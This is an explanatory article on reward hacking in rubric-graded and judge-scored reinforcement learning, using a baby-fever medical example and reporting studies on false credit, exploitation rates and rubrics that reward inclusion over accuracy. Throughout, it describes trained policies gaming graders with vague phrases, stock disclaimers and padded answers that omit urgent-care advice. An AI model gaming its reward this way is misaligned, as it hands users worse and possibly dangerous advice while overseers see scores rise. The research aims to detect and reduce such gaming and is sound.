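# How AI Models Game Rubric Graders and Holistic Judges

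## How rubric graders and holistic judges turn an answer into a score

A large language model first learns to predict text, and later training shapes how it answers people, such as how accurate, careful or brief it is. Much of that later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring answers become more frequent. In mathematics and programming, a short program can supply the score by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the code against tests. Most requests allow no such check. For example, nobody can write a program that separates good medical advice from bad. Paying people to read every answer produced in training is slow and expensive, so developers often use a second language model to score the answers.

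That second model can score an answer in two ways. A *rubric grader* checks the answer against separate written criteria, and a fixed rule combines its verdicts into one score. A *holistic judge* gives one overall score or preference, guided by a broad principle or a general idea of quality. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey that has not yet passed peer review, traces the distinction to educational assessment. According to the survey, examiners who marked by overall impression were prone to the halo effect, in which one strong feature influences the whole mark, and rubrics were introduced largely to counter it.

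Both grading styles allow *reward hacking*, also called gaming, in which the model being trained raises its score while the real quality of its answers stalls or falls. The form it takes depends on how the grader or judge produces the score.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the *policy*. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt and a grader scores each one. GRPO then updates the policy to make answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

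The size of the push on answer *i*, called its advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's score and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. DeepSeekMath's training run used 64 answers per question; experiments with rubrics tend to use fewer, often 8 or 16. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with its peers on that prompt. A poor answer gains ground if the others are poorer, and if all the answers tie, the policy learns nothing from their scores. Whatever feature lifts one answer above its neighbours in the grader's scoring gets reinforced, whether or not a human reader would care about it.

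### Scoring with a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the formulation that later work treats as standard. Every prompt has its own rubric, and each *criterion* in it carries a weight. One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. Its rubric gives a weight of 5 to applying the dosing formula, another 5 to recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours, and only 2 to explaining what the patient's base deficit indicates. A judging model considers each criterion separately and marks it met or not met. The score is the normalized weighted sum of those verdicts:

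$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion *j*, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, so scores are comparable between a prompt with seven criteria and one with twenty. The rule that combines the verdicts into one score is called the *aggregation*, and it is usually a weighted sum. Checking a mathematical answer against the known solution is equivalent to using a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1.

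A smaller example shows the arithmetic. A parent writes that their baby has a fever and asks what to do. (The rubric is invented, but "My baby has a fever" is a real prompt in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training whose main case is medical advice.) The policy replies: "How old is your baby? Go to emergency care now if the baby is under three months old, has trouble breathing or is hard to wake. Otherwise, offer small feeds often." The grader checks this reply against each item in the rubric.

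| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says when the baby needs urgent care | 3 | Met | 3 |
| Asks the baby's age | 2 | Met | 2 |
| Suggests fluids or extra feeds | 1 | Met | 1 |
| Suggests light clothing | 1 | Not met | 0 |
| Suggests keeping the room comfortable | 1 | Not met | 0 |
| Suggests taking the temperature again later | 1 | Not met | 0 |
| Total | 9 | | 6 |

The score is 6/9, or about 0.67. Suppose the policy wrote three other answers to the same parent, and these earned 4, 3 and 3 points. The group average is 4, and the four advantages are roughly 1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last two less likely, and leaves the second about as likely as before. This calculation uses only the total, so an answer can make up for missing an important criterion by meeting several easy ones. This weakness is known as *compensation*.

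Conventions differ on faults. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, has physician-written criteria worth anything from −10 to 10 points, with the negative ones reserved for things an answer should avoid. As *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the protocol, committing a fault subtracts points, so that the score for one conversation can fall below zero. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward the other way round, and an answer earns points for each fault it avoids. The choice matters more than it seems to. A blank page scores zero under the HealthBench convention, while under the alternative it collects full credit for every mistake it had no chance to make. (For Mahmoud and colleagues the point was moot, since every criterion in their data had a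 positive weight.)

The weights in a rubric are also judgments. Gunjal and colleagues labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and assigned these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 by hand. An essential criterion therefore counted slightly more than three times as much as an optional one, close to the ratio between urgent care and a minor tip in the fever rubric. The method doesn't guarantee that a doctor would choose the same ratio.

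### Scoring by overall impression

A holistic judge scores an answer as a whole, without a checklist. In the simplest version, which Gunjal and colleagues used as a training baseline, the judging model sees the question and the answer and rates overall quality from 1 to 10. The developers rescale that number and use it as the reward. Other prompts name specific qualities. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, has the judge give one rating that covers helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. This is still not a rubric, because the model returns a single number and the prompt doesn't specify how to weigh clarity against accuracy. Such a judge might give the fever answer above an 8 for putting the danger signs first or a 6 for being curt, and no one could predict which from reading the prompt.

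The judge can also compare two answers and name the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early reference point for this kind of grading, has prompts for both formats. A choice between two answers is not yet a score, however, so developers commonly train a further model, a *preference model*, that assigns a number to any single answer. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to the choices:

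$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2))}}$$

where *x* is the prompt and *R* the preference model's score. If one answer leads by a full point, the formula predicts that it wins about 73 per cent of comparisons. Training adjusts *R* until the predicted wins fit the recorded ones as closely as possible, and *R* then serves as the reward.

### Constitutional AI and feedback from principles

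The recorded choices originally came from people. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced some of those people with a model and a short list of written principles. Their work at Anthropic is the main source of the practice of steering a judge by broad principles. They objected to the cost of human labels and to the difficulty of interpreting them. A training run typically used tens of thousands of labels, and nobody could summarise what so many choices added up to, whereas people can read a page of principles.

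Their pipeline has two stages. In the first, a model trained only for helpfulness answers prompts that people or models wrote to provoke harmful replies. It then criticises its reply using a principle and rewrites it. It does this four times for each prompt, with a randomly drawn principle each time. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten replies, mixed with ordinary helpful ones to keep it useful.

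The second stage produces the scores. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to each provocative prompt. The researchers then give a separate feedback model the conversation, a principle and the two replies as options A and B, and record the probability it assigns to each letter. If it assigns 80 per cent to A, the training label for A is 0.8 rather than 1. These graded labels worked much better than labels of only 0 or 1. This process produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, none of them labelled by humans. Bai and colleagues added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained one preference model on the mixture, and used its score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

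Each comparison at this stage used one of sixteen principles, again drawn at random. The feedback model gave a preference between two whole replies and did not judge separate points, so the principles did not work as a rubric of sixteen criteria. Under one principle, the model had to judge which reply "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. If the two replies are to the worried parent, the model has to work out for itself that a missing emergency warning matters more than a missing tip about clothing.

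Later work simplified the pipeline. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) cut the constitution to roughly one instruction, to do what is best for humanity, and asked how far it could replace a list of specific prohibitions. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) described a direct variant that removes the preference model and uses an off-the-shelf language model's score for each answer as the reward during training. The 1-to-10 judge described above works the same way, so the policy learns directly from the judge's scoring habits.

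### Forms in between

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) arranges grading schemes by how finely they divide quality. The coarsest schemes give a single overall judgment. Analytic schemes score a few dimensions separately, and atomic schemes, such as the fever rubric, reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question.

In the intermediate form that matters most for training, the judge reads the whole checklist and returns one score. Gunjal and colleagues, who call this implicit aggregation, gave the judge all the criteria with their importance labels, told it to consider them together, and asked for a number from 1 to 10. With the fever answer, the judge would see all six lines and could notice that three tips are missing, but no formula would determine the deduction. It might take off very little if it judged the missing tips trivial. Gunjal and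 colleagues favor the method because nobody has to tune weights by hand. However, people can no longer trace a score back to particular verdicts.

A scheme can also keep the criteria separate but change how it combines them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups the criteria and awards a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in that group. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* reviews some schemes that give no points unless the answer meets every criterion on the list. Other schemes replace yes-or-no verdicts with the judge's estimated probability that the answer meets a criterion. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), this often makes little difference, because confident judgments give probabilities close to 0 or 1 anyway.

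Some grading methods don't fit on a single scale from holistic to atomic. Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same four generic criteria for every prompt, including that the answer be factually correct and concise. As with other rubric graders, each criterion gets its own verdict, and the verdicts are summed. But the criteria are so broad that the judging model has to work out most of what they require, much as a holistic judge would. In another comparison, they gave the judge no criteria, only a reference answer to measure against, which sets the standard in advance by example.

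### Why the score is a stand-in for quality

Developers want the parent to get good advice, but no formula measures that directly, so these numbers are only proxies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, says that AI feedback uses the probability that a model prefers one answer where the theory calls for the probability that a person does. The model's preference therefore stands in for human preference, which is itself only a rough guide to good medical advice.

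Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that once people optimise a statistic, it tends to stop tracking what it used to track. Reinforcement learning optimises the score at every step. In answers written before training, a tip about fluids may be a fair sign of a careful reply, so points and quality rise together. Once the tip earns a point, the policy learns to include it in careful and careless replies alike, so it is no longer a sign of care.

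Bai and colleagues saw this with their own preference model. Policies they trained for too long became overly harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or added stock comfort to most such replies, telling the user "you are valid, valued, and cared for". A warm phrase had presumably helped some replies win comparisons, and training led the policies to repeat it routinely.

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that rubric scores are also proxy objectives, because the policy learns to pass the rubric as one particular grader applies it. The score that the policy is trained to raise is the *training reward*, and a rise in it cannot by itself show that answers improved. To check that, researchers use a *reference judge*, a stronger or independent grader that plays no part in training. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three leading models from different companies, which they treated as a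 better measure of answer quality than the training grader, but not as the truth.

The choice between a rubric and a holistic judge determines who sets the standard and when. With a rubric, someone decides before training begins that an emergency warning is worth three points and a remark about clothing is worth one. Anyone can read that decision and object to it. But a quality that nobody listed earns nothing, and the fever rubric has no line for brevity or for leaving out bad advice. A holistic judge sets the standard as it scores. It can reward a good point that no rubric writer would have foreseen, but it can also reward a confident tone. Kundu and colleagues wrote that one of the significant drawbacks of their one-line constitution is that it leaves important questions of value to an AI model whose reasoning people cannot inspect.

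Both people and language models write rubrics. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, but in the main experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, language models wrote them from reference answers, averaging seven or eight per question. A more dependable difference between rubric grading and holistic judging is that a rubric exists in writing before the policy trains on it. A rubric still leaves the grader some latitude. Suppose the reply to the parent had said only "see a doctor if you are worried". The grader would have to decide whether that counts as saying when the baby needs urgent care, because the wording of the criterion does not settle it, and a third of the total score would depend on that decision.

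## When a rubric grader passes a criterion the answer does not meet

Suppose the grader accepts "see a doctor if you are worried" as saying when the baby needs urgent care. The criterion is right, but the grader has given *false credit* by marking it as met when the answer does not meet it. In a benchmark, this mistake makes one score slightly wrong, but in training it also changes what the policy learns to write.

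In one example, four replies to the parent deserve 5, 4, 4 and 3 points. The weakest asks the baby's age and suggests fluids, but it has only the line about seeing a doctor where it should list danger signs. If the grader wrongly adds the three points for urgent care, this reply scores 6, the highest in the group. Its advantage under the GRPO formula rises from about −1.4 to about 1.5, so training makes the worst reply more likely. Later groups will contain more vague lines about doctors, and the grader will credit many of those too.

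The policy can exploit only those grading mistakes that some feature of the answer triggers, such as a vague phrase that the grader reliably accepts. Random mistakes favour no particular way of writing, so they tend to cancel out over many answers. A mistake that adds the same points to every answer in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical analysis of training on automated checks, traces reward hacking to the policy producing accepted errors more often as it trains. This can happen without the policy understanding the grader.

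### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how much false credit arises in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, in four runs. Two runs used 12,519 medical prompts and two used 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection of rubrics generated automatically from reference answers. In each domain, one run used a weak grader and the other a strong one, with all other settings the same. The model wrote 16 answers per prompt and went through the data five times.

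To choose the graders, the researchers had several models mark the untrained policy's answers to 2,000 prompts. They compared the verdicts with the majority vote of their reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They chose GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, as the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, as the strong one.

| Grader and domain | Verdicts matching the panel | False credit | Credit wrongly withheld |
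|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Both graders gave false credit more often than they wrongly withheld it. In science, GPT-4o-mini gave more than four false credits for every credit it wrongly withheld. One rejected candidate, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave false credit in 37 per cent of its medical verdicts and wrongly withheld credit in only 1 per cent. Developers still use weak graders partly because strong ones cost substantially more to run.

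During training, the panel scored the same answers with the same rubrics, grading instructions and aggregation. Any gap between the training reward and the panel's score therefore came from different verdicts on the criteria. With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. In medicine the panel's score went from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, and stood at 0.36 by step 450. With the strong grader the two scores stayed close together throughout. (Even that does not prove the answers got better overall, since judges who saw no rubric often preferred the untrained model.)

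### The exploitation rate

A gap between two average scores does not show what the policy is learning at a given moment. For that, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an *exploitation rate*. Every 25 training steps they took the policy's answers to 300 test prompts and picked out the criteria that the training grader credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, counted by weight, that all three panel members reject:

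$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{k \in N_t} w_k J_k}{\sum_{k \in N_t} w_k}$$

Here $N_t$ is the set of criteria, across the test prompts, that the training grader has newly credited at checkpoint *t*. Each criterion *k* in that set has a weight $w_k$, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects the credit and 0 otherwise. Suppose the grader newly credits the fever reply for urgent care (weight 3), light clothing (1) and taking the temperature again (1). If all three panel members reject the urgent-care credit and accept the others, the rate for this reply is 3/5, or 60 per cent. If one panel member accepts the vague line about doctors, the rate is zero.

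With the weak grader, the share of newly credited weight that was for things no panel member found in the answers rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. The strong grader still gave a good deal of false credit, but the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend.

The weak grader's starting rates are higher than the 10 and 20 per cent in the table above because the two measures have different denominators. The table shows false credits as a share of all verdicts, including the many correct rejections. The exploitation rate is their share of new credits only, and an untrained policy meets so few criteria that even a modest number of mistakes makes up a large share of its credits.

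The rate, which is the share of the grader's new credits that are false, can also rise because false credits become more common or because valid ones become rarer. Both probably contributed to the rise in the medical run with the weak grader, since the panel's score had stopped improving by about the middle of training.

### Checks on another benchmark and larger policies

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the two medical policies on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, whose physician-written criteria were not used in training. Another model, GPT-4.1, graded the responses.

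| Training step | Score with weak grader | Score with strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of what it had gained. (The researchers put the loss at a quarter, but their scores give 19 per cent.) It still finished well above the untrained model. The training reward did not show the decline, because it kept rising until the end of the run or very close to it.

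The researchers repeated the medical run with the weak grader on the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 to test whether a small policy is especially prone to gaming because it has fewer honest ways to improve. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, as one would expect from more capable models, but their exploitation rates began near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points, much like the 7B model's.

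### Three kinds of false credit

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training grader credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the explanations from the grader and the panel, then wrote one sentence on why the grader was wrong. The researchers grouped these sentences into three kinds of error, and a smaller model sorted the cases into those kinds. The examples below are invented, and all concern the baby with a fever.

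| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Names a suitable fever medicine and says that the dose depends on weight | "Infant paracetamol can help." |
| The grader infers something the answer leaves unstated | 34.6% | Tells the parent not to give aspirin | A recommendation of paracetamol, with no mention of aspirin |
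| The grader accepts a loose match | 29.4% | Says to get emergency help for a rash that does not fade when pressed | "Keep an eye out for any rash." |

In most of the compound cases, the answer met only one of two joint requirements. This was the most common specific error, at 32.9 per cent of all cases. The other compound cases involved lists, as when a criterion asks for three danger signs and the answer gives two. In about half of the unstated-content cases, the grader supplied a missing claim from context, as with the aspirin. In the others, the answer made the main claim but left out a reason or qualification that the criterion also required. In most loose matches, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. In a smaller number, it substituted a related idea, such as a forehead thermometer for a rectal one.

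The grader made the compound errors even though its prompt included an instruction to mark a criterion as met only if the answer satisfied every part of it. The prompt made an exception for examples, so an answer did not have to include everything listed after words such as "including" or "for example". A grader might wrongly apply that exception to lists in which every item is required, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

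Other researchers have found similar leniency outside training. *LLM-Based Data Generation and Clinical Skills Evaluation for Low-Resource French OSCEs* (2026), a study of practical examinations for medical students, reports that models can be too permissive when a criterion joins several requirements with "and". In *Autorubric* (2026), a model marking students' chemistry answers tended to credit partial explanations that the human grader had rejected. On that criterion, the two agreed less often than they would have by chance.

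### Why the mix barely changes with a better grader

The weak grader gave about seven times as much false credit as the strong one, but the three kinds of error appeared in nearly the same proportions with both graders, in both domains and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from fundamental limits of rubric checking rather than the weaknesses of one model.

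A grader may pass an unmet criterion because grading one correctly takes several checks. The grader has to find every required part, confirm that the answer states it, and make sure it is the required claim rather than a similar one. An answer on the right topic usually offers some evidence for all of this, so a grader that stops at the first sign of evidence can go wrong at any of these points. A stronger grader may stop too early less often, but it still has to make the same checks.

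Evidence from unrelated graders partly supports this explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared ordinary language models with decision models, which return only probabilities for the permitted answers, without written reasoning. When one decision model, Jev, was confidently wrong, 96 per cent of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with about 50 per cent expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same vendors also made those errors.

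*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found much less overlap between graders' errors. It tested graders against 2,458 human-labelled verdicts on research reports and coding sessions. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 shared on average only 16 per cent of their errors on research reports and 21 per cent on coding. Leading models often treated fragmentary evidence as fully meeting a criterion, which is close to the compound error above.

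The results probably differ partly because the studies used different material. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at one model's most confident mistakes, and many of their criteria asked for ratings of quality, on which people also disagree. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that depended on subjective preference. When a criterion is clear, strong models may make the same kinds of mistake but on different answers. That would be consistent with a stable mix of errors, and a policy trained against one grader would then learn some tricks that fail with another.

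How Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the errors may also have made the mix look steadier than it was. They told GPT-5.4 to describe only the logical structure of each mistake, not its subject matter. If the weak grader mostly misread drug doses and the strong one mostly misread diagnoses, both kinds of mistake could end up in the same category. The graders may therefore have differed in which facts they got wrong, even though the proportions of each logical type were stable.

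### When a cheap grader is good enough

A grader's high error rate does not always spoil training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt et al., 2026) screened 52 graders and used twelve to train small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks. On a mixed set of HealthBench tasks, the 8B model scored 0.45 after training with the open-weight grader Gemma 4 26B and 0.46 with the costlier Grok 4.20. Grading 1,000 tasks cost about 45 cents with Gemma, compared with $133 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the study's reference judges.

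A grader's agreement with the reference judges did not reliably predict how well the policy trained with it would do. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the judges more closely than Grok 4.20 did, yet the policy trained with it scored only 0.37. Very poor graders could still do damage, and one left the smallest policy well below its untrained starting point. Plesner and colleagues point out that GRPO learns from the relative scores of competing answers, and agreement on separate criteria does not measure whether a grader gets those relative scores right.

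These results may be compatible with those of Mahmoud and colleagues, because a short training run could easily end before this kind of gaming does much harm. Plesner and colleagues planned runs of about 100 steps and did not test specifically for reward hacking. At step 100 in the Scale AI experiment, the policy trained with the weak grader was also improving, and its HealthBench score was only about 0.01 below that of its counterpart. The two policies clearly separated after step 200. The experiments differ in other ways, so their step counts are only roughly comparable.

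*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) needs no reference judge because it uses a task where an exact check gives the true reward for every answer. One over-generous grader reversed about 21 per cent of its selections between answers. Policies trained on its scores earned less true reward than policies trained on the exact check in every replication run, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs. This is stronger evidence that a lenient grader can cause gaming, although a task with an exact check is quite different from giving medical advice.

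### The limits of the evidence

In the Scale AI runs, a panel of three models identified the false credit, and no person read the answers to confirm it. The panel's members agree with human experts on separate criteria about as well as experts in comparable work agree with one another. Mahmoud and colleagues consider their exploitation rates a lower bound, because a credit counts as false only if all three models reject it.

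That reasoning holds if the panel's mistakes are mostly lenient or scattered, but not if its members are too strict in the same way. Peng and colleagues found that leading models sometimes treat wording or reasoning as necessary when the criterion does not require it. In most of Rao and Callison-Burch's comparisons of quality ratings, language models also gave lower ratings on average than people did. If the panel shared this tendency, some of the credits it classified as false were fair.

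Unanimity is also weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten agreeing model judges provide only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong together on about 5 per cent of the items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole test. The low overlap that Peng and colleagues found is more encouraging, because they tested GPT-5.4 itself and close relatives of the other two panel members. But if overlap means shared errors as a fraction of all errors that either model made, independent mistakes on the research reports would have overlapped by only about 4 per cent, compared with the 16 per cent they found.

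Shared strictness would probably inflate the exploitation rate in every run, so it would not easily explain why the rate rose with the weak grader and stayed level with the strong one. The decline on HealthBench also suggests a real loss of quality, since it appeared with a different grader and physician-written criteria.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once because of cost. Their confidence intervals measure variation across test prompts, but not across training runs with different random seeds. The upward trend appeared in both domains and at three policy sizes, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one run. The exact figures, including the peak at step 200, are less certain. The experiment also used only two graders, from opposite ends of the range, so it cannot show how accurate a grader must be before the exploitation rate stops rising.

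## When an answer meets the rubric and misses its purpose

In the Scale AI experiment, the strong grader's scores stayed close to the panel's, but both used the same rubrics, so their agreement shows only that the answers met more criteria. A rubric may lack a criterion for a quality that matters, which is called *omission*. It may also cover everything important but allow compensation, where points on some criteria make up for failures on others. In either case, a worse answer can score higher even when the grader judges every criterion correctly.

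### The same judges with and without the rubric

To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues collected answers to 500 medical prompts from the untrained model and from the final policy trained with the strong grader. The three reference models compared each pair of answers twice, once with the prompt's rubric and once without it. They chose the trained policy's answer on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric, but the untrained model's answer on 78.4 per cent when they didn't.

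The same models gave both sets of preferences, so a difference between judges cannot explain the reversal. The training grader's false credit cannot explain it either, because the panel applied the rubric itself. The ratings that the panel gave without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed. (The changes come from unrounded scores.)

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
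|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Judges working without a rubric were instructed to rate conciseness among other qualities, to count false claims, and to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions penalised much of what the policy had learned to write, so a prompt that gave more weight to thoroughness might have produced a smaller gap. The loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste, since few people would accept more errors in medical advice in return for more advice.

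Overall quality fell in all four training runs, but it fell less with the strong grader. In medicine the overall rating dropped by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31. Even in the science run with the strong grader, the trained policy won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons made without the rubric. Better grading therefore prevented much of the decline, and the rest had another cause.

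### Why rubrics mostly list what to include

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the cause in the rubrics. They had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts, about 26 per prompt. A *presence criterion* rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. An *absence criterion* rewards it for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented rule. Presence criteria carried 90.2 per cent of the weight and absence criteria 8.6 per cent, with the rest unclassified. Criteria rewarding specific factual statements made up almost half of the total.

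Rubrics lean this way because faults are harder to list than required content. Anyone who knows the subject can write a short list of what a good reply to the parent of a feverish baby should contain, but nobody can list every way to spoil it. The reply could give the wrong dose, bury the danger signs, repeat itself or sound certain where doctors are not, and each of these faults can take many forms. The models that wrote these rubrics also worked from reference answers, which show the facts to include but not the mistakes their writers avoided. Some faults may appear only after the rubric is finished, once training has changed how the policy writes.

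*Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes the imbalance in terms borrowed from information retrieval. A rubric of required items measures recall, the share of the required content that the answer contains, but not precision, the share of the answer's content that is correct and warranted. Adding ten irrelevant or false sentences to an answer that meets four criteria does not lower its recall, and may raise it if one of them happens to meet a fifth.

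The trained policy behaved as expected under this incentive. It met 42.5 per cent of presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6 per cent before training, while its success on absence criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The largest gain was on safety-disclaimer criteria, from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent. A stock sentence about consulting a healthcare provider can satisfy many of these criteria. Average response length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

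After training, the policy met the few criteria that required accuracy slightly more often (39.1 per cent of the time, up from 36.2), even though the judges without the rubric rated its accuracy lower. A general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" may catch few mistakes unless the grader actively searches for them.

Mahmoud and colleagues also followed the same prompts through training and counted the factual claims in each answer. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20). The share of claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with the number of criteria met (−0.01). This suggests that errors increased mainly because the answers made more claims, while each claim remained about as likely to be wrong.

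This evidence is correlational. Length, presence criteria and errors all rose during the same training runs, and the experiment did not include a policy trained on rubrics with more absence criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues say they have not established a cause and propose changing the mix of criteria as the next test.

Their check on HealthBench settles less than it first appears to. On HealthBench's prompts, the same policy's overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this weaker effect consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5 per cent of their weight to absence criteria. But the policy never trained on those rubrics and the judges who gave these ratings never saw them, so the smaller decline must have another source. It may be the prompts themselves, since the trained policy's answers to them averaged only 3,444 characters.

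In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) divided rubrics into separate dimensions of quality and found that some dimensions systematically got worse as the total score rose. They attribute this partly to qualities that the rubric does not cover and partly to uneven coverage. A policy gains most by favouring the dimensions with many criteria, so it has reason to neglect a quality that the rubric covers with only a few.

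### How easy points replace important ones

The fever rubric gives the most important item, the danger signs, the highest weight, but a reply can score higher without it. Suppose one reply only lists the danger signs and asks the baby's age. It gets 3 + 2 points out of 9, or about 0.56. Another asks the age and suggests fluids, light clothing, a comfortable room and taking the temperature again. It gets 2 + 4 points, or about 0.67, without telling the parent when the baby needs urgent care. If both replies were in the same group, training would favour the second, more dangerous one.

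Raising the weight of urgent care from 3 to 5 would reverse the order of these two replies, with scores of 7/11 and 6/11. But real rubrics are longer and offer many more easy points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* prints parts of a rubric with 32 criteria worth 233 points, written for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. A reply earns 10 points for listing the urgent warning signs and 8 for stating that the pains followed a car accident, although the patient has just said so.

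The study derives the incentive from the expected score, which replaces each yes-or-no verdict in the weighted sum with $p_i$, the probability that the policy's answer meets criterion *i*. Raising $p_i$ adds $w_i / \sum_j w_j$ times the increase, however hard the criterion is and whatever else the answer contains. In the fever rubric, a policy that becomes 30 percentage points more likely to give the danger signs gains 0.1 in expected score. It gains as much by becoming 30 points more likely to include each of three minor tips. Choosing the right danger signs takes clinical reasoning that a small model may not have, but it can easily add a reminder about fluids. This argument is about what the score rewards, and the study does not claim to prove that training always finds the easier way to raise it.

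### Higher coverage, lower appropriateness

To see whether training does find it, the researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts for 300 steps with a weighted sum as the reward. They repeated the run with three random seeds and scored the results on HealthBench in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on each conversation's detailed checklist, the kind of score that training raises. *Appropriateness* is the score on a smaller set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and the researchers kept out of training. These criteria concern whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, for example by clearly stating an emergency referral. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which played no part in the training reward, judged both.

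Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With the 8B version of the model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Published work usually reports coverage, and anyone who looked only at that figure would have concluded that training had helped.

When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and tested them every 50 steps on 300 prompts, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50 and ended at 23.8. In the Scale AI experiment, the harm from false credit became clear on HealthBench only after step 200. The two set-ups differ too much to compare their step counts directly, but stopping training early looks like a much weaker protection in the 4B runs.

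The answers also grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. One trained policy answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The first required the answer to convey enough urgency without alarm, and to refer the parent to care without being so wordy or indirect that it could distract them from seeking it. The second required the answer to ask for the missing facts that decide whether this is an emergency, or to give advice for each likely case. In another emergency, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

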